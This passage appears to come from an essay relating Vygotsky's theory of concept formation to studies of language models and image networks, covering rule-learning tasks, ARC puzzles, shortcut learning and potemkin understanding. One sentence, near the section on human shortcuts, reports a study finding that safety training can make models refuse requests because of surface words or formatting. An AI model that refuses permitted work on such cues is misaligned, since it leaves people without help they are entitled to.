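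An early study, in 2018, compared Inception-v3, then one of the best networks for recognising images, with Vygotsky's stages of concept development. It examined whether an artificial system could develop concepts as children do in developmental studies, and found important limitations in the learning methods popular at the time. Inception-v3 learned from photographs that people had already labelled, so, like the children Vygotsky described, it received the extension of each word ready-made. But it could not use words to direct its own attention, which Vygotsky thought essential to forming concepts. Language models can at least write something down and use it in their next step, so they may not share Inception-v3's limitations.

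Chuganskaya, Kovalev and Panov (2023), in *The Problem of Concept Learning and Goals of Reasoning in Large Language Models*, adapted standard psychological tests of conceptual thinking for language models. They sorted the wrong answers using the types of distorted thinking recognised by the cultural-historical school, which grew out of Vygotsky's work. They distinguished several types of error and suggested using such tasks to train models as well as test them.

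This method can show that a model makes errors a psychologist would recognise. It is less suited to finding pseudoconcepts, which mostly produce right answers. Similar errors can also have different causes. A person who groups a saw with a log may be thinking of cutting the log, whereas a model might group them because the two words often occur together.

### Learning what "wudsy" means

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) uses a task much closer to Vygotsky's blocks. Piantadosi and colleagues had run it with people in 2016. Participants have to work out the meaning of an invented adjective, such as "wudsy", from sets of one to five objects that differ in size, colour and shape. For each set, they pick the objects they think are wudsy, then learn which ones were. A full list has 25 sets, or about 75 objects.

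The experiment used 112 rules. In 34 of them, whether an object belongs to the concept depends only on its own features, as in "blue or small, but not both". The other 78 are relational, so membership can also depend on the other objects in the set, as in "the only blue object" or "the same shape as a yellow object".

Loo and colleagues gave ten language models the same task in words. Each model read descriptions of objects, such as "medium blue rectangle", along with the correct labels for all the earlier sets, and labelled each new object true or false. The descriptions already separate colour from shape, which is part of the work that Vygotsky cared about, but the model still has to determine which features matter and how they combine.

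GPT-4 did best on the feature rules, and Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google, did best on the relational ones. The table gives their accuracy on the last quarter of the objects, when they had seen the most examples.

| Learner | Feature rules | Relational rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |

The relational scores are less informative than they look, because GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 71% on a shorter version of the test with 14 sets, on which people scored 75%.

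To find out what lay behind the labels, Loo and colleagues had GPT-4 state its rule before labelling each set. They turned the stated rules into short programs and checked what each one implied for every object. They compared these rules with those of a Bayesian language-of-thought model, the kind of model that had best matched people on this task. Its designers supply logical building blocks, such as "and", "not" and "every". The model combines them into candidate rules and scores each candidate by

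*P*(rule | labels) ∝ *P*(rule) × *P*(labels | rule).

*P*(rule) is the rule's probability before any evidence, which is higher for shorter rules, and *P*(labels | rule) measures how well the rule accounts for the labels so far. The percentages below are the share of known labels that each final rule correctly predicts.

| True rule | GPT-4's rule | Bayesian model's best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Circle or blue | Blue, or a yellow or green circle (100%) | Circle or blue (100%) |
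| Blue or small | Small triangle or rectangle (70%) | Blue or small (100%) |
| The only blue object | Small blue rectangle or triangle (82%) | Larger than itself (86%) |
| Same colour as another object | Large circle, or medium triangle, or small circle that is not green (39%) | Same colour as an object of a different size or shape (100%) |

In the third row, the Bayesian model's best rule required an object to be larger than itself, which meant that nothing was wudsy. It still beat GPT-4's rule because so few of the objects were wudsy.

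GPT-4's final rule accounted for every label on 44% of the feature rules, compared with 82% for the Bayesian model. On the relational rules, the figures were 0% and 23%. GPT-4 seemed to combine the features of objects that had turned out to be wudsy. This resembles Vygotsky's associative complex, in which each block is included for a different reason, except that GPT-4 wrote the reasons down and then mostly followed them.

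A network can get a perfect score even if it has learned such a list. "Circle or blue" and "blue, or a yellow or green circle" disagree about a red circle, but they agree about every object in the experiment, which had only blue, yellow and green objects.

GPT-4's labels matched its stated rules about 96% of the time, and Loo and colleagues infer that both come from a common representation. A real concept requires such agreement between definition and use, but GPT-4 wrote each rule first and could refer to it while labelling, so the agreement may only show that it follows its own written instructions. Having to state a rule also lowered its accuracy by about five points on both kinds of rule, which suggests that it labels objects somewhat differently when it doesn't have to state one.

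People may use lists too. Participants in the 2016 study described their rules much less precisely than they seemed to apply them, so there are no human rules to compare with GPT-4's. Loo and colleagues suggest that people, like the model, sometimes find a rule that picks out the right objects without using the relation the experimenter intended.

They also compared how people and models learn over time, using the share of people who called each object wudsy and the probability that a model gave to "true". The Bayesian model had settings fitted to human answers, so they gave Gemma-7B a similar advantage by training it briefly on human answers to other lists of objects. On new lists, the trained Gemma-7B accounted for 84.8% of the variation in people's answers, significantly more than the Bayesian model did. Its accuracy tended to fall on the same objects as people's, probably because those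 objects contradicted a rule that had worked until then.

Learning the rules well doesn't by itself produce this fit. When Loo and colleagues trained Gemma-7B on the correct labels instead, it became more accurate but accounted for only 57.6% of the variation. The closer fit was about as good on 20 rules they had left out of the training, so the model hadn't just learned each rule separately. But training on the original rules did almost nothing for two new rules built from unfamiliar parts, which were about which colour was in the majority or minority.

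This is good evidence that a language model can learn rules the way people do, including the mistakes. It is weaker evidence that the model has the concept behind the rule, since people may lack it too. The Bayesian model found the true rule more often and resembled people less. The evidence also comes from two systems, GPT-4, which stated the rules, and Gemma-7B, which matched the people. Loo and colleagues leave open whether the "or" in a model's rule works exactly like the "or" of logic.

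### Right answers to abstract puzzles

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use notions that Chollet considered close to innate in people, such as objects, number and simple geometry.

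*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced easier puzzles in groups, each built around one concept, such as inside and outside. The puzzles in each group vary in how abstractly they use the concept, so a solver that relies on a narrow trick should fail some of them. People did far better than the machines of the time. Mitchell (2023) found in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* that GPT-4 was still well behind people, and that GPT-4V, which can process images, did worse than the text-only version.

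By 2025, the best models had caught up on the text version. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked whether the models had used the intended concepts. They gave three models all 480 ConceptARC test grids and had them state a rule with each answer. Then they judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that also fitted the examples, or wrong, and did the same for rules that people had written in an earlier study.

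In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. The models read the grids as digits, with an arbitrary digit for each colour. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the digits that occurred least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. The rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but it could fail if the colours had different digits.

The table shows the models' results on text when they could run Python code. The last column is the share of correct grids that came with an unintended or wrong rule.

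| Solver | Correct grids | Of these, unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 75.6% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 60.4% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 55.0% | 19% |
| People | 73.0% | 7% |

Beger and colleagues couldn't classify about a fifth of the human rules. Without those, the human figure is 9%, still well below the models'. But the people saw pictures, so they couldn't use tricks with digits, and nobody has tested whether people would use such tricks if they could.

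An unintended rule isn't necessarily a pseudoconcept in Vygotsky's sense. Claude's rule for the middle colour uses definite features in a fixed way. Its mistake is more like that of the learner who thinks "zum" means red. A few examples always fit many rules, and the intended rule is the one people find natural. The experiment therefore tests whether a model shares a human concept more than whether it has any concept at all.

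On some concepts, the models' rules seldom matched the intended one. In puzzles about which object lies in front of another, 71% of the models' rules that fitted the examples were unintended, and few mentioned depth.

When the models saw pictures, accuracy instead understated how often they grasped the intended rule. Gemini produced the correct grid only 6% of the time but stated the rule 24% of the time. Sometimes it grasped the rule but got the grid wrong because it misjudged the grid's size.

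Models also changed their rules from one attempt to the next. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 of the test grids, and the rule fell into the same class all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. Some of this variation is noise in the judging, since any two judges agreed about 85% of the time. But a model seems able to use the intended rule on one attempt and another rule on the next, so a single answer is weak evidence of whether it has the concept.

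### Puzzles that may be in the training data

A model's training data may include a published test and its answers. A model given Vygotsky's own puzzle might simply repeat from that data that "bat" means small and short. ConceptARC has been public since 2023, and the original ARC puzzles for longer.

One check is to change the parts of a puzzle that shouldn't matter. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in ARC grids with symbols such as "&" and "@". On the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 77% and 81% in two runs with digits, and 63% and 67% with symbols. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it scored about 23% in both runs with digits, and 17% and 13% with symbols. They concluded that training on ARC puzzles had tied the model too closely to the digits. The model might also track odd symbols less accurately for reasons unrelated to memory. Either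 way, it kept most of its score on the original ARC.

Another way to check for memorisation is to test models on new puzzles. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a program that generated 1,600 of them for the same 16 concepts. Eight open models averaged 54% on the old puzzles and 31% on the new ones. Memorised answers could explain the gap, but some of the new puzzles are probably also harder. In the new counting puzzles, the solver has to draw the count as stripes over the original grid, whereas in the old ones it usually went in a separate bar. Without human scores on both sets, the gap is only weak evidence of memorisation.

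The new puzzles have ten test grids each, so they better test whether one rule lies behind all the answers. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Even a solver who had the right rule would solve all ten only 35% of the time if they had a 10% chance of error on each grid (0.9¹⁰). Still, in many of the puzzles where the model solved some grids but not others, it may have found a rule that only partly overlapped with the right one.

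Mondorf and colleagues tested this explanation on a small network called VARC, which they trained from scratch on the new puzzles, so it had no earlier exposure to them or to anything else. It fully solved 2% of the puzzles when given three examples of each, and 58% when given 24, which was more than any of the large models solved. The additional examples presumably included cases where the right rule and its rivals gave different answers. Three examples often don't include such cases, so a network may fail these puzzles as much because the examples leave several rules possible as because it can't form the concept.

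### Near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI

The surest protection against memorised answers is to keep the test secret. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, holds back some puzzles for this purpose. After its 2024 competition, an early version of o3 scored 88% on a set of unpublished ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose later but just as steeply. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the winning score in the annual competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that the winning system ran offline on hidden puzzles, so it could not remember the answers or look them up. It could still have practised on many similar puzzles.

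ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, and has to discover the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number taken by people new to the game (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The best verified score on the partly secret set of games was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July.

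*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% in a setup that also preserved its reasoning between moves. It took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has scored 100% in a setup that also preserves reasoning.

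Much of the early failure therefore had little to do with concepts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. A person who forgot most of their thinking after every move would also seem to lack concepts.

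These results are hard to reconcile with Vygotsky's view that a system of connections could form only complexes. The task requires more than sorting blocks does, because the model has to work out which features of an unfamiliar game matter without being told, then act on its conclusions, and it wastes moves if they are wrong.

But the score counts actions, so two different rules that lead to the same actions get the same score. GPT-6 Astra's notes give some idea of which rule it used. ARC Prize found that the model described how each game works in compact logical rules, using its own shorthand. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, welcomed this, but wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the key question is how robust the ability is, and that the scores don't show this.

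Researchers could examine those notes the way Beger and colleagues examined the rules for ConceptARC. ARC-AGI-3 also represents colours as numbers, so a model could again rely on the numbers without lowering its score. If the model's rules are about the objects in a game, they should still work when someone renumbers the colours halfway through.

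## Tests that separate a concept from its usual companions

Renumbering the colours in a game changes something that shouldn't matter and leaves everything else alone. Similarly, many experiments on neural networks separate two features that nearly always occur together in training, to test which one the network follows.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Its simplest example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training images was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon was in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout. When location no longer matched shape, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the objects were rather than what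 they looked like. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training images, since the moons were smaller.

### Why training favours shortcuts

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its *loss*, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Any feature that predicts the right answer reduces the loss, whether or not it is what makes the answer right. Once the network relies on one such feature, learning another reduces the loss little further.

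Suppose a network gives each picture a score *z*, which is positive for "cat" and negative for "dog". A common loss for a picture of a cat is log(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>), and training on it pushes the score higher with a strength of 1/(1 + *e*<sup>*z*</sup>). This strength is 0.5 when *z* is 0 and about 0.007 when *z* is 5. If the texture of the fur alone brings the score to 5, the push to learn from the cat's shape is about one seventy-fifth of what it was at a score of 0. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes a related mathematical result called gradient starvation, in which the trained network responds less to one feature when another is stronger.

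Which feature a network relies on depends partly on how easy each one is to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) created artificial data with two features and varied how reliable and how prominent each one was. When one feature gave the right class 90% of the time and the other 85%, the networks relied too heavily on the less reliable one if it was 64 times as prominent. This bias was stronger in deeper networks, and purely linear ones had little of it. So a network learning "zum" might go by colour if colour is much easier to detect, even though height is right every time.

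*Position* (2026) calls for more research on the course of training and cites evidence that networks learn simple statistical patterns before complicated ones. For example, language models learn early in training which word tends to follow which. The paper cautions that networks may learn the simple patterns first only because those patterns are more common in the data.

The preference for easy features is strong but not inevitable. In a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, each image combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or truck, and either half was enough to give the answer. The networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle did not change their answers. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that changing only the activation function, a simple formula that a network applies to the numbers in each layer, can shift the preference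 towards either half. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examined the strongest components of networks trained on the same task and found that these components responded to the vehicles. A network that answers by a shortcut may therefore also have learned something about the other feature.

More training data can make a shortcut less attractive. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training data. The cost of a rule *p* on *N* examples is

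cost(*p*) = *L*(*p*) + *N* × *D*(*p*),

where *L*(*p*) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and *D*(*p*) is the number of extra bits per example needed to correct its predictions. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per example, while the right rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes none. The shortcut is cheaper up to 3,000 examples, and the right rule is cheaper after that.

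But still more data can justify an even more complicated rule that exploits peculiarities of the training set, such as signs of where each photograph was taken. Marty and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits that had misleading colours and watermarks, and the networks switched between features in the order the theory predicted. According to this theory, training on vast amounts of text should stop language models from relying on many crude shortcuts but may lead them to learn subtler ones.

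### Texture and shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiment on shortcuts. It used 1,280 images of one object repainted with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and four image-recognition networks sorted the images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time and the networks between 17% and 43%. ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, chose it 22% of the time.

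The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs where texture is often enough to identify the category. A network restricted to patches nine pixels wide, too small to show an animal's outline, still had the right answer among its top five guesses for 70% of the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified images by shape 81% of the time.

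If a network always classified by texture, its category would be closer to Vygotsky's potential concept, in which a child keeps to one feature out of something like habit. It would not be a complex, because every member would belong for the same reason. But ResNet-50 followed shape in about a fifth of its answers, so it probably used a mixture of cues.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, question whether texture is the right name for what these networks used. They note that the borrowed texture also filled the background, which gave it an advantage. People in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one feature at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture. When they cut each image into a six-by-six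 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up small shapes such as an ear, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76% and ConvNeXtV2, a newer network, kept 65%. ResNet-50 still differed from people, but mainly because it depended on small details of shape.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many of the original images were hard even for people to recognise. They also criticised the experiment's scoring, which gives a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

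By the original measure, later models are closer to people. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reports that a very large vision network matched people's preference for shape better than earlier models had. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested models that combine vision with language. When choosing from a list of categories, these models mostly followed the shape between 53% and 74% of the time.

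### Snow and overlapping words

A classifier can also use the background as a shortcut. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which all the wolves and none of the huskies had snow behind them. The classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers had chosen the photographs deliberately, though people often retell the result as an accident. They wanted to know whether highlighting the parts of a picture the classifier relied on would help people spot a bad classifier. Of 27 students with some training in machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw the highlights and 3 did afterwards.

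The same fault also occurs by accident. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognised cows on grass but not on a beach, and one that labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did much worse at new hospitals. It had learned to identify each X-ray's hospital, partly from a metal token in the image, and to use this as a clue because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others.

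These failures resemble what Vygotsky called a collection, in which a cup and saucer are grouped because people use them together. But a child who puts a cow with some grass can still point to the cow. The classifier treats the grass as evidence that the picture shows a cow, and its one-word answer doesn't show whether it can tell the cow from the grass. More recent vision models are less prone to this, and Gavrikov and colleagues note that these models mostly classify a picture by the object in the foreground.

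In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for shortcuts in models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using a large public dataset, MNLI. They suspected three shortcuts and counted the training examples that supported or contradicted each. The counts overlap because each shortcut in the table is a special case of the one above it.

| Shortcut: the second sentence follows if it… | Example where this is wrong | Supporting | Contradicting |
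|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the first | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| is an unbroken stretch of the first | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| is a complete grammatical part of the first | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

When they apply, the last two shortcuts are right about 95% of the time, as often as colour was in the first set of "zum" blocks. The first shortcut is right 89% of the time, but about half of its exceptions have "not" or a similar word only in the first sentence of the pair. A model could handle those exceptions by learning that such pairs contradict each other.

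McCoy and colleagues then wrote HANS, a test with 30,000 sentence pairs. In half of them, the shortcuts give the wrong answer. Four models that had done well on MNLI were nearly always right when the shortcuts were right. When the shortcuts were wrong, the models mostly scored below 10%, though guessing would give 50%. A score near zero is stronger evidence of a shortcut than a score of 50%, because it means the model is consistently following a wrong rule.

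However, BERT, the best of the four, was inconsistent. It correctly labelled 39% of pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second, but none like "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". This resembles an associative complex, in which the grounds differ from case to case, more than a potential concept. But a child's complex can change from one moment to the next, whereas a trained network's weights stay fixed, so BERT would give the same answers if tested again.

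In a follow-up, McCoy and colleagues trained BERT on the same data 100 times, varying only the random elements. All 100 copies scored about 84% on the ordinary test, MNLI, but their accuracy when subject and object changed places ranged from 0% to 66%. Copies that relied on quite different rules could therefore get nearly the same MNLI score.

Adding examples like those in HANS to the training data made the failures less severe, and larger pretrained models needed fewer such examples. In 2020, Lifu Tu and colleagues found that pretrained models did better because they learned from the few training examples that contradict a shortcut. When those examples were scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models without pretraining. A small number of exceptions can be enough for a pretrained model to replace the shortcut, rather than just memorise the exceptions.

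### A model of planetary orbits

A harder case is a network whose predictions are almost perfect. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions without explaining why they move that way. Isaac Newton's laws explained why and also applied to other problems, such as the tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that could predict orbits had learned Newton's laws.

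Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. Its task was to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions, including in solar systems that were not in its training data.

To find out what lay behind the predictions, Vafa and colleagues looked at how the network learned new tasks. The way a learner generalizes beyond its examples is called its *inductive bias*. If the network had learned Newton's mechanics, its guesses should depend on the *state* of the system in that theory, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Their test, which they call an inductive bias probe, has five steps.

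1. The experimenters invent a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a weighted sum of positions and velocities.
2. They train a copy of the network further on 100 examples of that quantity.
3. The copy predicts the quantity for many new inputs.
4. The experimenters repeat this with 100 different quantities, starting from the original network each time.
5. They check whether inputs with similar states received similar predictions across all the copies, and compare the results with those of a simple model that receives the true state directly.

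The procedure tests whether the network's guesses follow the orbit's state. It doesn't require the network to guess any one quantity correctly, because 100 examples may fit many formulas. The guesses followed the state poorly, and the copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

A second experiment concerned gravity itself. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

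*F* = *G* × *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict this force, then used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five random samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same search found Newton's law every time for the model that received the true state.

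A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network couldn't have inferred that mass from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network two correct forces from each solar system in the test. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and it didn't find Newton's law either.

A network that used a different law for each group of solar systems would resemble Vygotsky's complexes, where the reason for membership varies from one member to the next. As long as it only predicted orbits, it would also be a good example of a pseudoconcept, because its answers would match Newton's. But the formulas are weak evidence that the network uses five laws, because the search program returns the best formula it can find even when the predictions are mostly noise.

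The probe gave a more mixed result for Othello, a board game in which players place black and white tiles. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves until its top choice was legal 99.9% of the time. They then trained copies of it on small sets of positions with random labels, giving identical positions the same label. The first two rows of the table show the scores, where 1 is perfect.

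| | Untrained transformer | Transformer trained on moves |
|---|---|---|
| Treats identical positions alike | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Treats different positions differently | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy at saying which colour has more tiles, after further training | 75% | 96% |

Learning the game didn't improve the network's grasp of the board by the first two measures, but improved it a great deal by the third. The second score may understate the trained network's grasp, since a good player might also guess that two similar positions have the same label. Vafa and colleagues found that the network was especially likely to treat positions alike if they allowed the same legal moves. Its training gave it the least reason to distinguish those positions. Grouping positions by their legal moves is coarser than the rules of Othello require, but it has a single basis, so it isn't a complex.

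Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed because Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network an unrelated symbol for each. The network had to learn from scratch which bins were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could hardly find a law that depends on distance.

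Liu and colleagues gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training. They then checked which quantities they could read from the activations. When a transformer received the last 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less accurately. When it received only the last two, the reverse was true. The first transformer seemed to make predictions from the ellipse, as Kepler did, and the second from the force, as Newton did. However, the first made better long-range predictions.

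The planets in the experiment all orbited a sun of the same mass, so neither network had to learn how mass affects gravity. A quantity can also be readable from a network's activations without the network using it. But the experiment weakens the inference that if a network doesn't use Newton's laws, its predictions have no single basis. A network that fits an ellipse to every orbit treats them all alike, so it has a concept of an orbit, even though that concept wouldn't help it predict tides.

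Vafa and colleagues also gave a small test to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other forces. Most of the results were poor. But the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the test partly measured whether the models would connect the numbers with gravity unprompted.

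### Reworded problems

Experimenters usually can't control what a large language model was trained on, but they can change the wording of a question. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems, which lowered many models' scores. They also added irrelevant details. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis over three days, and five of the kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Details like this lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-preview and by about 65 for a small model.

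These models are now two years old. The result also has more than one explanation. A model might treat "smaller" as a signal to subtract, a shortcut much like word overlap. Or it might reasonably try to use the detail, as a pupil might, because every detail in a school problem normally matters.

Models can also score lower on reworded problems because they have seen the originals. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models did better on public mathematics problems than on equivalent unpublished ones. The gap tended to be larger for models that were more likely to reproduce the public problems word for word. The same paper cites a 2025 study of arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols, in which models relied on the symbols' usual associations instead of applying the abstract rules. This result is closer to a failure of a concept, since someone who understands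 addition should be able to use a new sign for it.

Counting how often a model skips steps does not distinguish sound shortcuts from guesses. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), small models learned to solve problems such as (*a* − *b*) × *c* by writing out each step. They were more likely to skip the subtraction when *c* was a number that often made the answer zero. Anyone who understands multiplication would also skip it when *c* is itself zero. But for some other values of *c*, zero was only a likely answer, so skipping the subtraction meant guessing.

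*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the written reasoning of 18 models with 54 recordings of people thinking aloud. The people used more abstract ideas, while the models more often worked through surface details one by one. But suggesting a better way to organise the reasoning improved the models' performance on complex problems by up to 67%, so at least some of their failures came from not using abilities they had.

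### Human shortcuts and ambiguous tasks

People take shortcuts too. Kargupta and colleagues cite the psychologist Peter Wason's finding that people often fail to apply a logical rule to abstract symbols but succeed when the same problem is about a familiar social rule. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), people learned categories defined by a simple rule with exceptions, and they tended to follow the rule alone at first. From one block of trials to the next, 30% of those using only the rule also mastered the exceptions, compared with 12% of those not yet using the rule. For these learners, the shortcut was a step towards the full category, much as Vygotsky thought pseudoconcepts were a step towards concepts.

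Relying on a feature's usual companion is also sensible when there is no better evidence. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a test in which experimenters coloured a banana purple in a photograph, then gradually removed the colour. In five of the six models, the expectation that bananas are yellow had more influence as the colour faded. Guessing that a grey banana is yellow is reasonable, though it would be a mistake to guess yellow when the banana is clearly purple.

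People can often drop a shortcut after a single counterexample, as the adults in the block experiment did. The image networks and BERT needed further training to drop theirs. A language model can also respond to a counterexample in its instructions, so a fair comparison with people would give the model one.

Broader training data separates many features that occur together in a narrow dataset. Data from across the internet includes pictures of cows on beaches and sentences in which the lawyer calls the judge. But Geirhos and colleagues warned in 2020 that larger datasets still contain systematic biases, and the same problem can arise in later, narrower stages of training. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026), for instance, reports that safety training can teach models to refuse requests because of particular words or formatting.

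Some of the tests also have no right answer. A cat with an elephant's skin is not a real animal, and neither shape nor texture makes something a cat, since a statue can have a cat's shape and a hairless cat lacks the usual texture. Geirhos and colleagues told their human participants that there was no right or wrong answer. Their experiment shows that the networks generalised differently from people, but someone with a good concept of a cat could answer either way.

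With models that follow instructions, experimenters can remove the ambiguity by saying which feature they want. When Gavrikov and colleagues did this, the share of answers based on shape varied only from 49% to 72%. If the models had full control over which feature they used, the range should have been much wider. But some of the textures may have been unrecognisable. Kim and colleagues found that even people often disagreed about which texture an image contained.

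## Whether models can apply the concepts they define

Another way to find out what someone means by a word is to ask for a definition. Vygotsky distrusted this method, and *An Experimental Study of Concept Development* opens with his objections. Like Sakharov, he thought that a definition may show what a child has learned more than how the child thinks. Because a definition explains words with other words, it can reveal which words a child connects with one another, but not how the child connects them with things. Defining an isolated word also doesn't show how the child uses the concept to solve a problem.

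Asking someone to define a word tells us more about whether they understand it if they then have to use it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested language models this way in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*.

### Exams for people and exams for models

Mancoridis and colleagues began by asking why a short exam can show that a person understands a concept. Their answer is that people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

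Let *f*(*x*) be 1 if someone accepts *x* as correct for a concept and 0 if not, and let *f*\* be the right set of answers. *F*<sub>h</sub> is the set of all the ways in which people interpret the concept, including the right one. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions *S* such that

if *f* is in *F*<sub>h</sub> and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

So anyone who misunderstands the concept will get at least one question in *S* wrong. But a model that misunderstands it in a way no person does could answer every question in *S* correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages built as façades. They conclude that an exam for people is valid for models if models and people have the same possible misunderstandings. It is enough, though, that every misunderstanding a model could have is one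 a person could also have.

This is the masking argument applied to exams. A model might recite the syllable pattern of a haiku but accept any three short lines about nature as a haiku. If people never fail in this way, those who write exams for people have no reason to check for it.

### From definition to use

The experiment covered 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models defined each of the 32 concepts, and the researchers judged 94% of the definitions correct. They then gave the models three kinds of task.

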